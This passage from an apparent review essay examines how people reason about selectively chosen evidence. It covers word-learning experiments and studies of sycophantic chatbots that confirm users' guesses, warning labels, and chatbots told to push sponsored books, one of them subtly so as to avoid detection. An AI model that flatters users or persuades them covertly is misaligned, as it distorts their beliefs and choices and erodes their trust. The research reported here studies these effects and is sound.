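Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2007. Participants learned a made-up word, such as "wug", from three objects of the same narrow kind. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word pointed out all three. In the other, the teacher pointed out one, and the participant picked two more and was told they were also wugs. Participants then judged whether the word also applied to objects of the same broad kind that looked somewhat different.

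A learner should generalize a new word more narrowly from examples a teacher picks than from examples she picks herself. In one later version of the experiment, each broad kind had fifteen objects, five of each of three narrow kinds. If "wug" covered all fifteen and the teacher drew three at random, all three would be of the same narrow kind only about one time in fifteen. When the learner picks the objects herself, any match among them reflects her own choice, so it isn't evidence of how far the word extends.

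Xu and Tenenbaum found the predicted difference in 14 adults and 24 children. The effect in adults was 1.49 standard deviations, but with so few people the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 2.97. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, reported five attempts to repeat the result, each with 41 to 500 participants. All five effects were in the same direction (0.17, 0.33, 0.45, 0.59 and 0.71 standard deviations), but only the two largest were statistically significant. Combining these with the original results gave an effect of 0.53, about a third of the original adult estimate.

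The replications had to drop learners who picked something other than the narrow kind, because those learners had not seen the same three examples as everyone else. In the largest experiment this removed 63 of the 500 recruits, all from the learner condition. The remaining learners had chosen objects that looked like the first one, and may be cautious people who generalize narrowly anyway. If so, the true effect is somewhat larger than the estimate.

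### When something is missing from the examples

To test the leptine reasoning, Hayes and colleagues asked 184 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that a whole category had a property that three of its members shared. The three were either similar (rabbits, raccoons and squirrels) or varied (dogs, rats and whales). One group read that the examples were "deliberately chosen to best illustrate the variety of living things" with the property. The other read that the examples came from a student opening a book on plants and animals at random pages.

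The group with deliberately chosen examples gave lower ratings overall (4.33 against 5.23), and variety affected its ratings more. This is the right pattern, because someone who wanted to illustrate variety but offered only rabbits, raccoons and squirrels probably had nothing more varied to offer. But about 30 percent of this group gave varied examples little or no extra weight.

The instructions described a helpful teacher more than a random draw from a list, so the experiment does not isolate strong sampling. The groups also differed in more than the story they heard about how the examples were chosen. Earlier work had found that a story alone had less effect, so to make the random story believable, the researchers gave the group that heard it extra items, such as chickens, condors and coconuts, as evidence about mammals.

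In one of the experiments in *Selective sampling and inductive inference* (Hayes, Banner and colleagues, 2019), 225 people imagined using a robot to look for a valuable substance, plaxium, in the rocks of a distant planet. Everyone saw the same twelve small rocks, all containing plaxium. One group learned that the robot's claw could pick up only small rocks. The other learned that the robot collected the first rocks that a plaxium-sensitive camera detected. Participants had to answer every question about the instructions correctly before they could start.

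The absence of large rocks means something different in the two cases. The researchers describe the filter by a function S(d), which is 1 for data that can get through and 0 for data that cannot. The probability of seeing d is then its share of everything that gets through:

P(d | h, S) = P(d | h) S(d) / Σ P(d′ | h) S(d′)

Suppose half of all rocks are large, and two hypotheses start out equally likely: either only small rocks contain plaxium, or all rocks do. With the claw, every rock would be small and contain plaxium under either hypothesis. With the camera, each rock would have an even chance of being large if all rocks contained plaxium, so each small rock halves the odds of that hypothesis.

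| Small rocks seen | Correct posterior that large rocks contain plaxium, claw | The same, camera |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |

The groups' ratings did not clearly differ after two rocks, but after six and twelve the camera group was clearly less willing to believe that large rocks contained plaxium. That group evidently noticed what was missing and gave it more weight as the sample grew.

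They did less well when the inference had a further step. If large rocks are rare, a camera will seldom find one even if they all contain plaxium. In a later experiment, 789 people saw pictures in which either one rock in seven or six in seven were large, and then nine small rocks with plaxium. If those proportions are taken literally, the probability that large rocks contain plaxium should be 0.20 in the camera condition when large rocks are rare and practically zero when they are common. In the claw condition, it should be 0.50 in both cases. People's answers in the camera and claw conditions should therefore have differed less when large rocks were rare. There was no clear evidence that they did, and three similar experiments gave essentially the same result. The effect appeared only when the researchers made the proportions more extreme and displayed them prominently.

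People can also treat the absence of a sentence as evidence that it is ungrammatical. Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, taught adults an invented language in which one verb appeared 18 times in one word order and never in another that most other verbs allowed. Some participants heard the grammatical sentences from an adult speaker of the language. Others classified the same sentences as grammatical or not and received feedback. Participants who heard the speaker overwhelmingly judged the verb ungrammatical in the missing word order, whereas most of those who classified sentences accepted it. The absence of a word order is a reason to doubt it when the sentences come from a speaker who could have used it, rather than from a list of test items.

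### Options that someone meant to offer

People may reason the same way about a menu of options. In *The Intentional Selection Assumption*, Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues (2021) propose that people assume the options in front of them were chosen deliberately, and infer from them what the person offering them considers important. They tested this with newspaper subscriptions. Participants could buy online access, print delivery for $125, or both for the same $125. In the intentional condition, the newspaper offered all three. In the accidental condition, participants learned that the print-only offer was still there because nobody had updated the website, though they could still buy it. A control group saw only the online and combined options.

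In the first experiment, with 106 people and online access at $59, overall choices differed between the intentional and accidental conditions (p = 0.049). But the difference was not significant among people who chose one of the two options offered to all groups. The published counts for the accidental condition also add up to 36 people in a group of 35. The second experiment, with 97 people and online access at $99, gave a clearer result. Among people who chose one of the two shared options, 18 of 30 bought the combined subscription in the intentional condition, compared with 8 of 31 in the accidental condition and 11 of 33 in the control group. People in the intentional condition also rated print access as more important.

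This experiment has no correct answer, because wanting a printed newspaper is not a mistake. The accidental story may also have suggested that the paper was giving up on print, which is a reason to avoid print regardless of who chose the options. Still, the results suggest that people may not assume random selection when nobody mentions how a set was put together. Colantonio and colleagues argue that participants in ordinary experiments may also assume that someone chose the options for a purpose. A user with that habit might treat an AI assistant's examples as if a helpful teacher had chosen them, and would then trust them more than random ones.

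### Sensitive to selection and still wrong

These participants' results seem to contradict those from paid estimation tasks, in which many people ignored selection. This is partly because psychologists usually test whether two groups differ, while economists measure how far each answer is from the correct posterior.

Suppose one group learns that a persuader chose an A from ten balls, and another learns that someone picked the A blindly. The correct posteriors are 0.60 and 0.82. Suppose the groups answer 0.75 and 0.82 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each. The difference is then about half a standard deviation, close to Lewis and Frank's combined estimate, and would be easy to detect with 200 people in each group. The neglect parameter would be (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.82 − 0.60) = 0.68. A psychologist could correctly report that people take selection into account, and an economist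 could correctly report that they neglect about two thirds of it. Real receivers in the urn experiment also adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough.

The psychologists' data rarely allow the economists' calculation, because a rating of 4 out of 7 is not a probability. The correct posterior for leptine also depends on which categories a participant considered and how likely she thought each one was. Hayes, Banner and colleagues say that they describe how people reason and make no claim about how rational the answers are.

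The tasks also differ in difficulty. A participant needs no arithmetic to notice that a plaxium camera should have found large rocks by now, and any answer that moves downward counts as sensitivity. Enke's participants had to estimate the missing values and include them in an average. Hayes, Banner and colleagues also regard estimating an average from a cut-off sample as a different kind of problem from theirs. Difficulty may also explain why their prediction about rare rocks failed, since it required participants to combine the filter with a second quantity, and why the Spanish students who knew the rule succeeded, since their task was simpler.

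Another likely reason is that the explanation of how the examples were chosen is the most prominent part of a cover-story experiment. Participants read it just before they see the examples, and may guess that the researcher wants them to use it. In Enke's experiment, participants worked through a task full of numbers between learning the rule and giving their answer, which may be why a reminder helped.

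In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee found that most people generalize as if they believed in a mixture of weak and strong sampling, though the weight given to each varies widely from person to person. Enke, by contrast, found few people who consistently made a partial correction. Someone who is unsure which sampling rule applies has good reason to mix the two, but Enke's participants knew the rule and so had no such reason.

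### A chatbot that draws examples from the user's guess

The chatbot in Batista and Griffiths' model, which draws its examples from the user's own guess, uses strong sampling from the wrong category.

Their proof that users' average belief stays the same is short. Let p(h) be the user's belief in hypothesis h before she talks to the chatbot. She names one hypothesis, h\*, with probability p(h\*), and the chatbot draws an example d from p(d | h\*). She believes d came from the world, so she updates by Bayes' rule, with denominator Σ p(d | h′) p(h′).

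To find her average belief after the exchange, multiply each possible posterior by the probability that she sees the example that leads to it. The chatbot produces d with probability Σ p(d | h\*) p(h\*), summed over the hypotheses she might name. That is the same sum as the denominator above, so the two cancel:

average belief in h afterwards = Σ p(d | h) p(h) = p(h)

The last step holds because, for any h, the probabilities of all possible examples add up to one. The chatbot produces examples as often as the user expects to see them, so on average they cannot change her beliefs.

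For example, suppose a user has seen one real A and believes with probability 0.82 that the urn is red rather than yellow. She says "red" 82 percent of the time and "yellow" otherwise, and the chatbot then draws a ball from an urn of the color she named.

| Ball from the chatbot | How often she sees it | Her belief in red afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.386 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.241 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.209 | 0.78 |
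| D | 0.164 | 0.50 |

These beliefs average 0.82 when weighted by how often each ball appears, which is the same as her starting belief. If the urn is yellow, a ball actually drawn from it would have lowered her belief to 0.69 on average. The chatbot has therefore kept her from getting this correction without making her more confident on average.

Individual users become nearly certain over time. If a user begins at 0.50 and keeps saying "red", each ball multiplies her odds on red by about 1.7 in a typical run, so after ten balls her belief is around 0.995. A user who keeps saying "yellow" becomes just as sure of yellow. The average of their beliefs is still 0.50, but both users are nearly certain and one is wrong. Users who choose a hypothesis again for each example also eventually become nearly certain, since their beliefs keep moving until almost no example can shift them.

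The result about averages depends on people naming hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, but many would always name the one they think most likely. The user whose belief in red is 0.82 would then always say "red", and one ball would raise her belief to 0.85 on average whatever the color of the real urn, so the model understates the harm for such users.

### Guessing the rule behind three numbers

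In the 2-4-6 experiment, 557 participants guessed what the rule was and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. In each of two further rounds, the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, presented a new sequence, and participants guessed and rated again. The rule required only that the numbers be even, so a guess such as "even numbers that go up by two" counted as wrong.

Batista and Griffiths assigned each participant to one of five versions of the chatbot. The first presented even-number sequences from a random list prepared in advance. The second picked sequences that fitted both the true rule and the participant's guess, so someone who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8-10-12. The third picked sequences that fitted the true rule but broke the guess, such as 2-8-14. The fourth, the default, ran the game without instructions about which sequences to pick. The fifth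 had instructions to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, and 11.8 percent of its users found the rule.

| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behavior | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

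The random group's loss of confidence was mostly justified, since seven in ten of these participants still had the wrong rule at the end and they had seen evidence against their earlier guesses. In the default group, confidence rose even though 94 percent ended with a wrong rule. The default chatbot was statistically equivalent to the one that deliberately gave examples fitting the participant's guess, both in how many people found the rule and in how confidence changed, within margins of half a standard deviation.

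The comparison between random sequences and the default chatbot was exploratory, but the gap of 23.6 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. The planned comparison, between sequences that fitted the guess and sequences that did not fit it, showed a difference of only 5.7 points in discovery, which was not significant, but a clear difference of 30 points in confidence.

### What the number experiment leaves unmeasured

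The results fit the model's prediction that users take the chatbot's examples at face value, but Batista and Griffiths did not test that assumption directly. Participants never learned how the chatbot chose its sequences, and the researchers did not ask them what they assumed. A participant who grew more confident after seeing 8-10-12 may have failed to consider how the sequence was chosen, or may reasonably have assumed that the game would show her a counterexample if there was one.

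A cover-story design would separate these explanations. The researcher could tell a random half of participants that the chatbot looks for sequences that fit both their guess and the true rule, and check that they understood. These participants should sometimes treat a sequence that fits their guess as evidence against it. Suppose a participant guesses "goes up by two" and thinks the only alternative, "all even", is equally likely. The numbers run from 1 to 100. If her guess is right, the chatbot can choose among 96 sequences, half of them odd. If the rule is "all even", it can choose only among the 48 even ones. Seeing 8-10-12 is therefore twice as likely under "all even", and the correct posterior for that rule is 0.67, rising to 0.80 after a second even sequence. If she instead took 8-10-12 at face value, as a random example of the true rule, it would raise her belief in her guess above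 0.999, because a random triple of even numbers would hardly ever go up by two.

After the last round, the researcher could simply ask the participant for the probability that the chatbot would have shown a sequence that contradicted her guess if one existed. Asking some participants before their final rating and the rest afterwards would help show whether the question itself makes people suspicious. Users may also form their assumptions during the conversation, though true examples give them little evidence of how they were chosen. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a user who knew that her chatbot might be sycophantic was misled more often when it selected facts than when it could invent them, probably because selection is harder to detect.

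Participants received a flat $1.10, so a careful rating earned them nothing extra. Rewarding accuracy would be simple here, because the researcher knows the rule. She could ask participants how likely it is that 3-5-7 fits the rule, and give more accurate answers a better chance of winning a prize. This question would also measure the beliefs of people whose guesses about the rule are vague, and it would distinguish people who believe the rule is "goes up by two" from those who believe it is "all even", since 3-5-7 fits only the first.

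Dropout is a more ordinary problem. In the random group, 16.1 percent of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent of those whose sequences fitted their guess. People may leave when a task frustrates them, and those who left may have been the least likely to find the rule. Dropout cannot explain the main result, because even if a fifth of the random group had left and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate would be about 24 percent, still four times the default group's. It could matter for smaller differences, such as 14.1 versus 5.9 percent. Paying people for finishing would help, as would reporting results under the least favorable assumption about those who left.

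The default chatbot is the hardest case because nobody knows its selection rule. It made up its sequences, so there is no record of what else it could have shown. A researcher could give it a fixed pool of, say, 200 even-number sequences, require it to choose from them, and log each choice along with the guess that prompted it. Sending the same message many times would show how often the model picks each sequence, which is the selection rule needed for Bayes' formula. Repeating this with pools built for other rules would show how the choices depend on the true rule. With a short list of candidate rules and each participant's initial probabilities for them, the researcher could then calculate a correct posterior for every conversation.

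Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did part of this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. About 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Most of the decisions had real payoffs. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after chatting with an assistant that behaved like an ordinary commercial one, or after chatting with a more sycophantic version. The researchers had listed 201 considerations for and against the possible choices, and used another model to record which ones the assistant raised.

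The ordinary assistant raised a given consideration in about 40 percent of conversations when the consideration supported the participant's leaning, and in about 26 percent when it opposed that leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. The more sycophantic version brought them together less, but did not drive them further apart than people who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent had expected the assistant to push people apart.

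Conlon and Schwardmann think that users roughly allow for the sycophancy they are used to. They may be right, but users who took every argument at face value could also have moved closer together, because more than a third of the considerations the assistant raised went against the participant's leaning. A person who had thought of no objections would learn something from these. In the number game, by contrast, a chatbot that shows only sequences that fit the guess never raises an objection.

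A log of this kind also shows what users should conclude when the assistant mentions no objections. Suppose a user thinks there is an even chance that a serious objection to her plan exists, and the assistant mentions none. If it raises existing objections 26 percent of the time, as the ordinary version did, the probability that one exists falls only to 0.43. With the more sycophantic version, which raised opposing considerations about 15 percent of the time, the probability falls to 0.46. A user who assumed that the assistant mentions every serious objection would put the probability at zero.

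## Stated skepticism and changed inference after a disclosure

The participants in the 2-4-6 experiment never learned how the chatbot chose its sequences. One remedy is a disclosure, a statement telling users who chose the information, why, or by what rule, such as a "Sponsored" tag on a product or a banner warning that a chatbot tends to agree with its users. Regulators rely on such statements. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to let users know they are talking to an AI.

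After a disclosure, a researcher can check whether people noticed it, whether they remember it, whether they think worse of the source, and whether they conclude something different about the subject. Stated skepticism is what people say about a source's trustworthiness, objectivity or bias. Inference change is the shift that a disclosure causes in what they believe about the subject itself. Suppose an observer learns that a persuader looked through ten balls before showing her an A. She may read this carefully, recall it afterwards, call the persuader biased and still put the chance of a red urn at 0.82. She would avoid accepting a bad bet only if she lowered that estimate toward 0.60.

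To make that move, she has to work out how often the persuader would have found an A in a yellow urn, and memory and distrust aren't enough for that. Distrust may not even justify a different conclusion. If the persuader had only one ball and had to show it, the correct posterior is still 0.82, even though he is just as biased. A shopper may also think a salesman is honest and still allow for how he picks his examples. Measuring only people's opinions of the source therefore doesn't show whether they discounted the information.

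People can remember a disclosure almost perfectly without it changing their conclusions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and 97.8 percent of them recalled it correctly. Some may have guessed, since 29.5 percent of people who saw no label also claimed to remember one. But if those who forgot the label guessed "yes" at that same rate, about 97 percent of the group actually remembered it. The chatbot raised support for its policy by 13.1 points out of 100 with the label and by 12.6 points without it.

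A small difference like this may mean that the label has no effect, or that the study was too noisy to detect one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, deciding in advance to treat the two groups as equivalent if the data ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The adjusted difference was 0.06 points, and its 90 percent confidence interval, from −1.97 to 2.08, was well within those limits, so the groups met the criterion for equivalence.

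However, the label gave people almost no new information, because 98 to 99 percent of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. A longer disclosure that also revealed the chatbot's persuasive intent did reduce the chatbot's influence. To test whether skepticism changes the conclusions people draw, a researcher needs a disclosure that creates some skepticism.

### Warnings about an agreeable chatbot

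Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tried this with 2,610 people. Each discussed a conflict from their own life, such as a time they had excluded someone, in eight turns with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only the banner above the chat differed.

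One group saw no banner. A second saw an AI label stating only that the chatbot was AI and not human. A third saw the sycophancy warning, which added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth saw the harm warning, which included that sentence and added that such behavior harms people's relationships and well-being. Participants then rated the chatbot, rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right, and answered three questions about repairing the relationship, for example by apologizing.

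The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and the group without a banner, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the two conclusions about the conflict.

| Outcome | AI label | Sycophancy warning | Harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | less than 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
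| Perceived objectivity | less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | less than 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in having been right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Both explicit warnings significantly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was and their wish to return to it, but neither significantly changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence, and that they may give a false sense of protection.

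The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of at least 0.15 standard deviations, and decided in advance to accept "no meaningful improvement" only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of that size or larger. For belief in having been right, an improvement is a decrease, and the intervals for the explicit warnings extend to decreases of 0.19 and 0.20, so by the researchers' own rule they do not rule out a meaningful improvement. For willingness to repair, the harm warning meets the rule, since its interval stops at 0.09, but the sycophancy warning does not.

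The warnings also created very little skepticism. A difference of 0.11 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen warned participant will give a lower objectivity rating than a randomly chosen unwarned one only about 53 percent of the time. If a drop of one standard deviation in trust lowered a user's belief that she was right by half a standard deviation, which would be a strong connection, the warnings should have lowered that belief by about 0.05 to 0.09, since they lowered trust ratings by 0.11 to 0.18. The actual estimates were 0.08 and 0.09. Detecting an effect of 0.08 as reliably as the study could detect 0.15 would have required about 2,500 people in each group instead of 700.

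The results therefore don't yet show that the skepticism failed to carry over. The estimated shifts in belief are almost as large as the shifts in perceived objectivity, and the gaps between them are much smaller than the uncertainty in either. A statistically significant shift in one measure but not the other doesn't show that the two shifts differ.

### How much the warnings left in place

Ibrahim and colleagues had no group that talked to an impartial chatbot, so their experiment cannot show how much influence there was to remove. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers gives a rough idea of its size. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a personal conflict with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot, in the same eight-turn format. The sycophantic chatbot's users rated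 themselves 1.03 points more in the right on the seven-point scale than the other group did, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship.

The widths of the confidence intervals imply standard deviations of about 1.6 and 1.9 points, so the effects are roughly 0.63 and 0.26 standard deviations. The largest decrease within the harm warning's confidence interval is 0.20 standard deviations, about a third of the effect on belief in having been right. If the two samples are comparable, explicit warnings left at least two thirds of that effect in place.

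The results on repair are less conclusive when compared with the effect of sycophancy. The label study was designed to detect effects of 0.15 or larger, and 0.15 is nearly three fifths of the whole effect of sycophancy on willingness to repair. If a warning undid half of that effect, the study would miss it about one time in three. The interval for the sycophancy warning is consistent with a recovery of up to two thirds of the effect. Only the interval for the harm warning rules out a recovery of more than about a third.

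### Accuracy figures for an AI that guesses ages

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) measured beliefs as probabilities, a finer measure than ratings from 1 to 7. (DGP stands for data-generating process.) Its 377 American participants looked at photographs of 160 faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then recommended either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after a recommendation. To reward accuracy, the study used one randomly chosen belief to determine each participant's chance of a $6 bonus under the binarized scoring rule.

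About half of the participants learned nothing about the AI. The others learned that it was right about 76 percent of the time, that it was better than most people but worse than the best, and that it used only the photograph. Each recommendation also came with a reminder that the AI correctly classified about 83 percent of people over 21 and about 70 percent of people under 21. At the end, everyone estimated how often the AI had been right.

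| How often the AI was right | Actual | Estimate with details | Estimate without details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 76.3% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| When it recommended "Over 21" | 73.3% | 70.9% | 65.1% |
| When it recommended "Under 21" | 80.0% | 62.2% | 58.3% |

Only the difference for "Over 21" recommendations was statistically significant. Some informed participants may have mixed up two percentages. The AI correctly identified 70 percent of people under 21, but its "Under 21" recommendations were correct 80 percent of the time because it seldom gave them for anyone older.

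The details made no visible difference to how participants revised their beliefs. In both groups, participants barely changed their answers when the AI confirmed a confident first answer, and changed them most when it contradicted one. Overall, 78.6 percent of second answers were identical to the first. The share of answers on the correct side of 50 percent rose from 61.8 to 66.2 percent, with no significant difference between the groups. The AI was right 76.3 percent of the time, so participants would have done better by copying it.

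The details gave these people little new to act on, since they raised the average estimate of the AI's overall accuracy by only 1.2 points. Across participants, each additional ten points of estimated accuracy went with about 0.034 more weight on the AI's recommendation, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the average weight was 0.34. If the same relation held for beliefs that the details had changed, 1.2 points would add 0.004, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect. Opinions of the AI did go together with its influence, so the apparent failure to use the details mainly reflects how little they changed those opinions. Kovach and colleagues note that accuracy figures may matter more when people start out with a poor idea of how accurate the AI is.

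The experiment also provides little evidence about how people respond to selection. Kovach and colleagues disclosed how accurate the AI was and showed participants its recommendation for every face, so there was no missing evidence to allow for. Someone who learns that a source shows only favorable evidence has to work out what the rest might look like, instead of directly applying a number such as 76 percent accuracy.

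### When the process is unknown

The right answer cannot be determined for participants who received no details, because it depends on how often the AI recommends "Over 21" for people who are over 21 and for people who are not. By Bayes' rule, the recommendation multiplies the odds that a person is over 21 by the ratio of these two rates. Moving from a probability of 0.30 to 0.90 multiplies the odds by 21, which would be correct if the rates were about 84 percent and 4 percent. Staying at 0.30 would be correct if the rates were equal.

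Kovach and colleagues conclude that there is no unique correct posterior when the process is unknown. Some process would justify almost any revision, so a researcher cannot call a single answer wrong, except when a person gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. That person should never revise it, whatever the AI recommends, because multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero.

The AI's overall accuracy rates give participants only part of what they need to interpret its answer. At its actual rates on these photographs, "Over 21" multiplies the odds by 0.825/0.300 = 2.75, which raises a belief of 0.50 to 0.73. This assumes that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to what the participant has already seen in the photograph. Suppose the person in the photograph is wearing heavy makeup, and the AI says "Over 21" about 60 percent of under-21s who wear it, instead of the usual 30 percent. If it still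 says this about 82.5 percent of women over 21 with such makeup, a belief of 0.50 should rise only to 0.825/(0.825 + 0.60) = 0.58. To calculate this, a participant would need the AI's error rates for similar faces.

A researcher can still look for inconsistent beliefs. When participants had put the probability at 10 percent or less and the AI said "Over 21", their average belief rose from 2.5 to 31.8 percent, multiplying the odds by 18. When they had started between 40 and 50 percent, it rose by about 8 percentage points, multiplying the odds by only about 1.4. Participants thought the AI was right about two times out of three, and a source that accurate should roughly double the odds. These averages do not describe any individual's reasoning, because most participants did not change their belief at all. Some of the large changes may also come from participants reconsidering a hasty first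 answer, since the median first answer took four seconds.

The sycophancy warning has the same difficulty. Suppose a user thinks there is an even chance that she was in the right, and assumes that a chatbot would agree with her 90 percent of the time if she was and 30 percent if she was not. Its agreement raises her belief to 0.75. Then she reads that it may agree even when she is wrong. If she takes this to mean 40 percent of the time, her belief should fall to 0.69, and if 60 percent, to 0.60. The chatbot in the experiment was instructed to side with every user, so its agreement justified no change from 0.50, but users could not tell that from the word "may". A researcher who uses such a warning can test whether beliefs move in the right direction, but she cannot say how far they should move unless she discloses the rule.

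### Sponsored books with a label

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured choices instead of beliefs. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one from a catalog of 5,495, and randomly designated one in five of the displayed books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The chatbot either listed the sponsored book first with a neutral description or was told to persuade people to choose it. In one version of the persuasive condition, participants were warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and those books were labeled "Sponsored". In another, the chatbot was told to persuade subtly and avoid detection.

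At the end, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. The last column shows the average share of those books that were sponsored, counting zero for people who reported no bias.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Identified the sponsored books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
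| Neutral chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Subtly persuasive chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The label and warning nearly doubled the share of people who noticed bias, but they lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points. The confidence interval, adjusted for the number of comparisons, runs from a decrease of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8. Salvi and colleagues had planned for effects of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. They also ran the two conditions a few weeks apart, in January and February 2026, so some of the difference may come from who participated. Even with a decrease of 15.2 points, 46 percent of people would still have chosen a sponsored book, far more than with the neutral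 chatbot.

Noticing the persuasion did not protect people in the conditions without a label either. The openly persuasive chatbot was easier to detect than the subtle one, but it influenced more choices.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers noticed the label but did not take it into account when judging the chatbot's advice. Their evidence comes from an offer at the end of the study, when participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. In the group with the label, 38.8 percent kept the book. After the researchers revealed the purpose of the study and which books had been sponsored, the share fell to 33.8 percent. It fell by about the same amount in the persuasion groups that had seen no label, as might be expected if people had learned nothing from the label. This is suggestive, but the researchers also told participants that the study was about manipulation by AI, and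 some may have reacted to that description rather than to facts they had overlooked.

The low detection rate is hard to interpret because Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed "any bias" in the assistant's recommendations. Someone who read the warning and saw every label might answer no because she did not consider openly labeled advertising biased. The researchers did not ask whether participants remembered the labels, so the 39.9 percent may reflect opinions about the chatbot more than attention to the disclosure.

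The label may also have led people to doubt the wrong descriptions. It marked the sponsored book, but much of the slant was in how the chatbot described the other four, giving them short, flat descriptions or adding caveats. These two tactics were the strongest predictors of whether someone chose the sponsored book, though this is a correlation because the chatbot chose its own tactics in each conversation. A shopper who distrusts the praise for the labeled book still has four alternatives that sound dull. To correct for the chatbot's selective descriptions, she would have to raise her opinion of those four by imagining what an impartial assistant would have said about them.

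None of these choices is a mistake in itself. The computer picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse than the rest on average, and a shopper who ignored the chatbot's opinions would have no reason to avoid them. The experiment shows that the chatbot still influenced the labeled group as a whole, but not which shoppers discounted its advice.

### Why doubts may not reach the conclusion

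One explanation is that people accept a disclosure but don't work out what it implies. Good laboratory evidence supports this. Many of Enke's participants ignored missing draws that they knew about, and some evaluators in the two-bin game accepted worthless projects from a computer whose strategy they knew. A user with a conflict has a harder task than either group because she has to reconstruct what the chatbot left out. Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic chatbot was less likely than the other one to mention the other person or that person's point of view. A warning that the chatbot favors her side does not supply this missing information.

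Ibrahim and colleagues propose that people may think the warning applies to others but not to themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. This would explain how a user could trust the chatbot less in general and still accept its verdict on her own conflict. She may think that it flatters people who are wrong, but that she is right. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* offers some indirect support, since its participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. But in the warning experiment, nobody asked participants how much they thought the chatbot had swayed them or anyone else.

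Another possibility is that the influence is emotional, so a factual warning does not reduce it. Ibrahim and colleagues found that neither explicit warning made people feel significantly less understood, validated or cared for, with differences of at most 0.07 standard deviations. This fits an emotional explanation, but it does not show that those feelings made people think they were right. The best evidence is against this explanation. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a one-sided presentation of facts drove the increase in extreme and certain attitudes, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy had its effect whether the chatbot's answers sounded human or machine-like. Emotion may still matter more when the conversation is about the user's own behavior than when it is about a general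 opinion.

The outcome measure's whole-number answers may also be too coarse, though this is less of a problem than the size of the groups. A shift of 0.09 standard deviations is about 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, so roughly one person in seven would have to move down a step. That can happen even if everyone's belief changes only slightly, because some people will be close to the boundary between two answers. The wording of the question is a more serious problem. "In the right" combines beliefs about what happened, beliefs about how the other person felt and the user's own moral standards, so a user may conclude that she hurt her friend more than she had thought and still give herself a 6.

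Of the four explanations, the missing calculation has the strongest support, but nearly all of it comes from tasks with balls and numbers. Before asking why skepticism failed to carry over, a researcher should check that the disclosure created enough of it. In the experiments with the agreeable chatbot and the age-guessing AI, opinions changed so little that even a perfectly consistent person would hardly have changed her conclusion.

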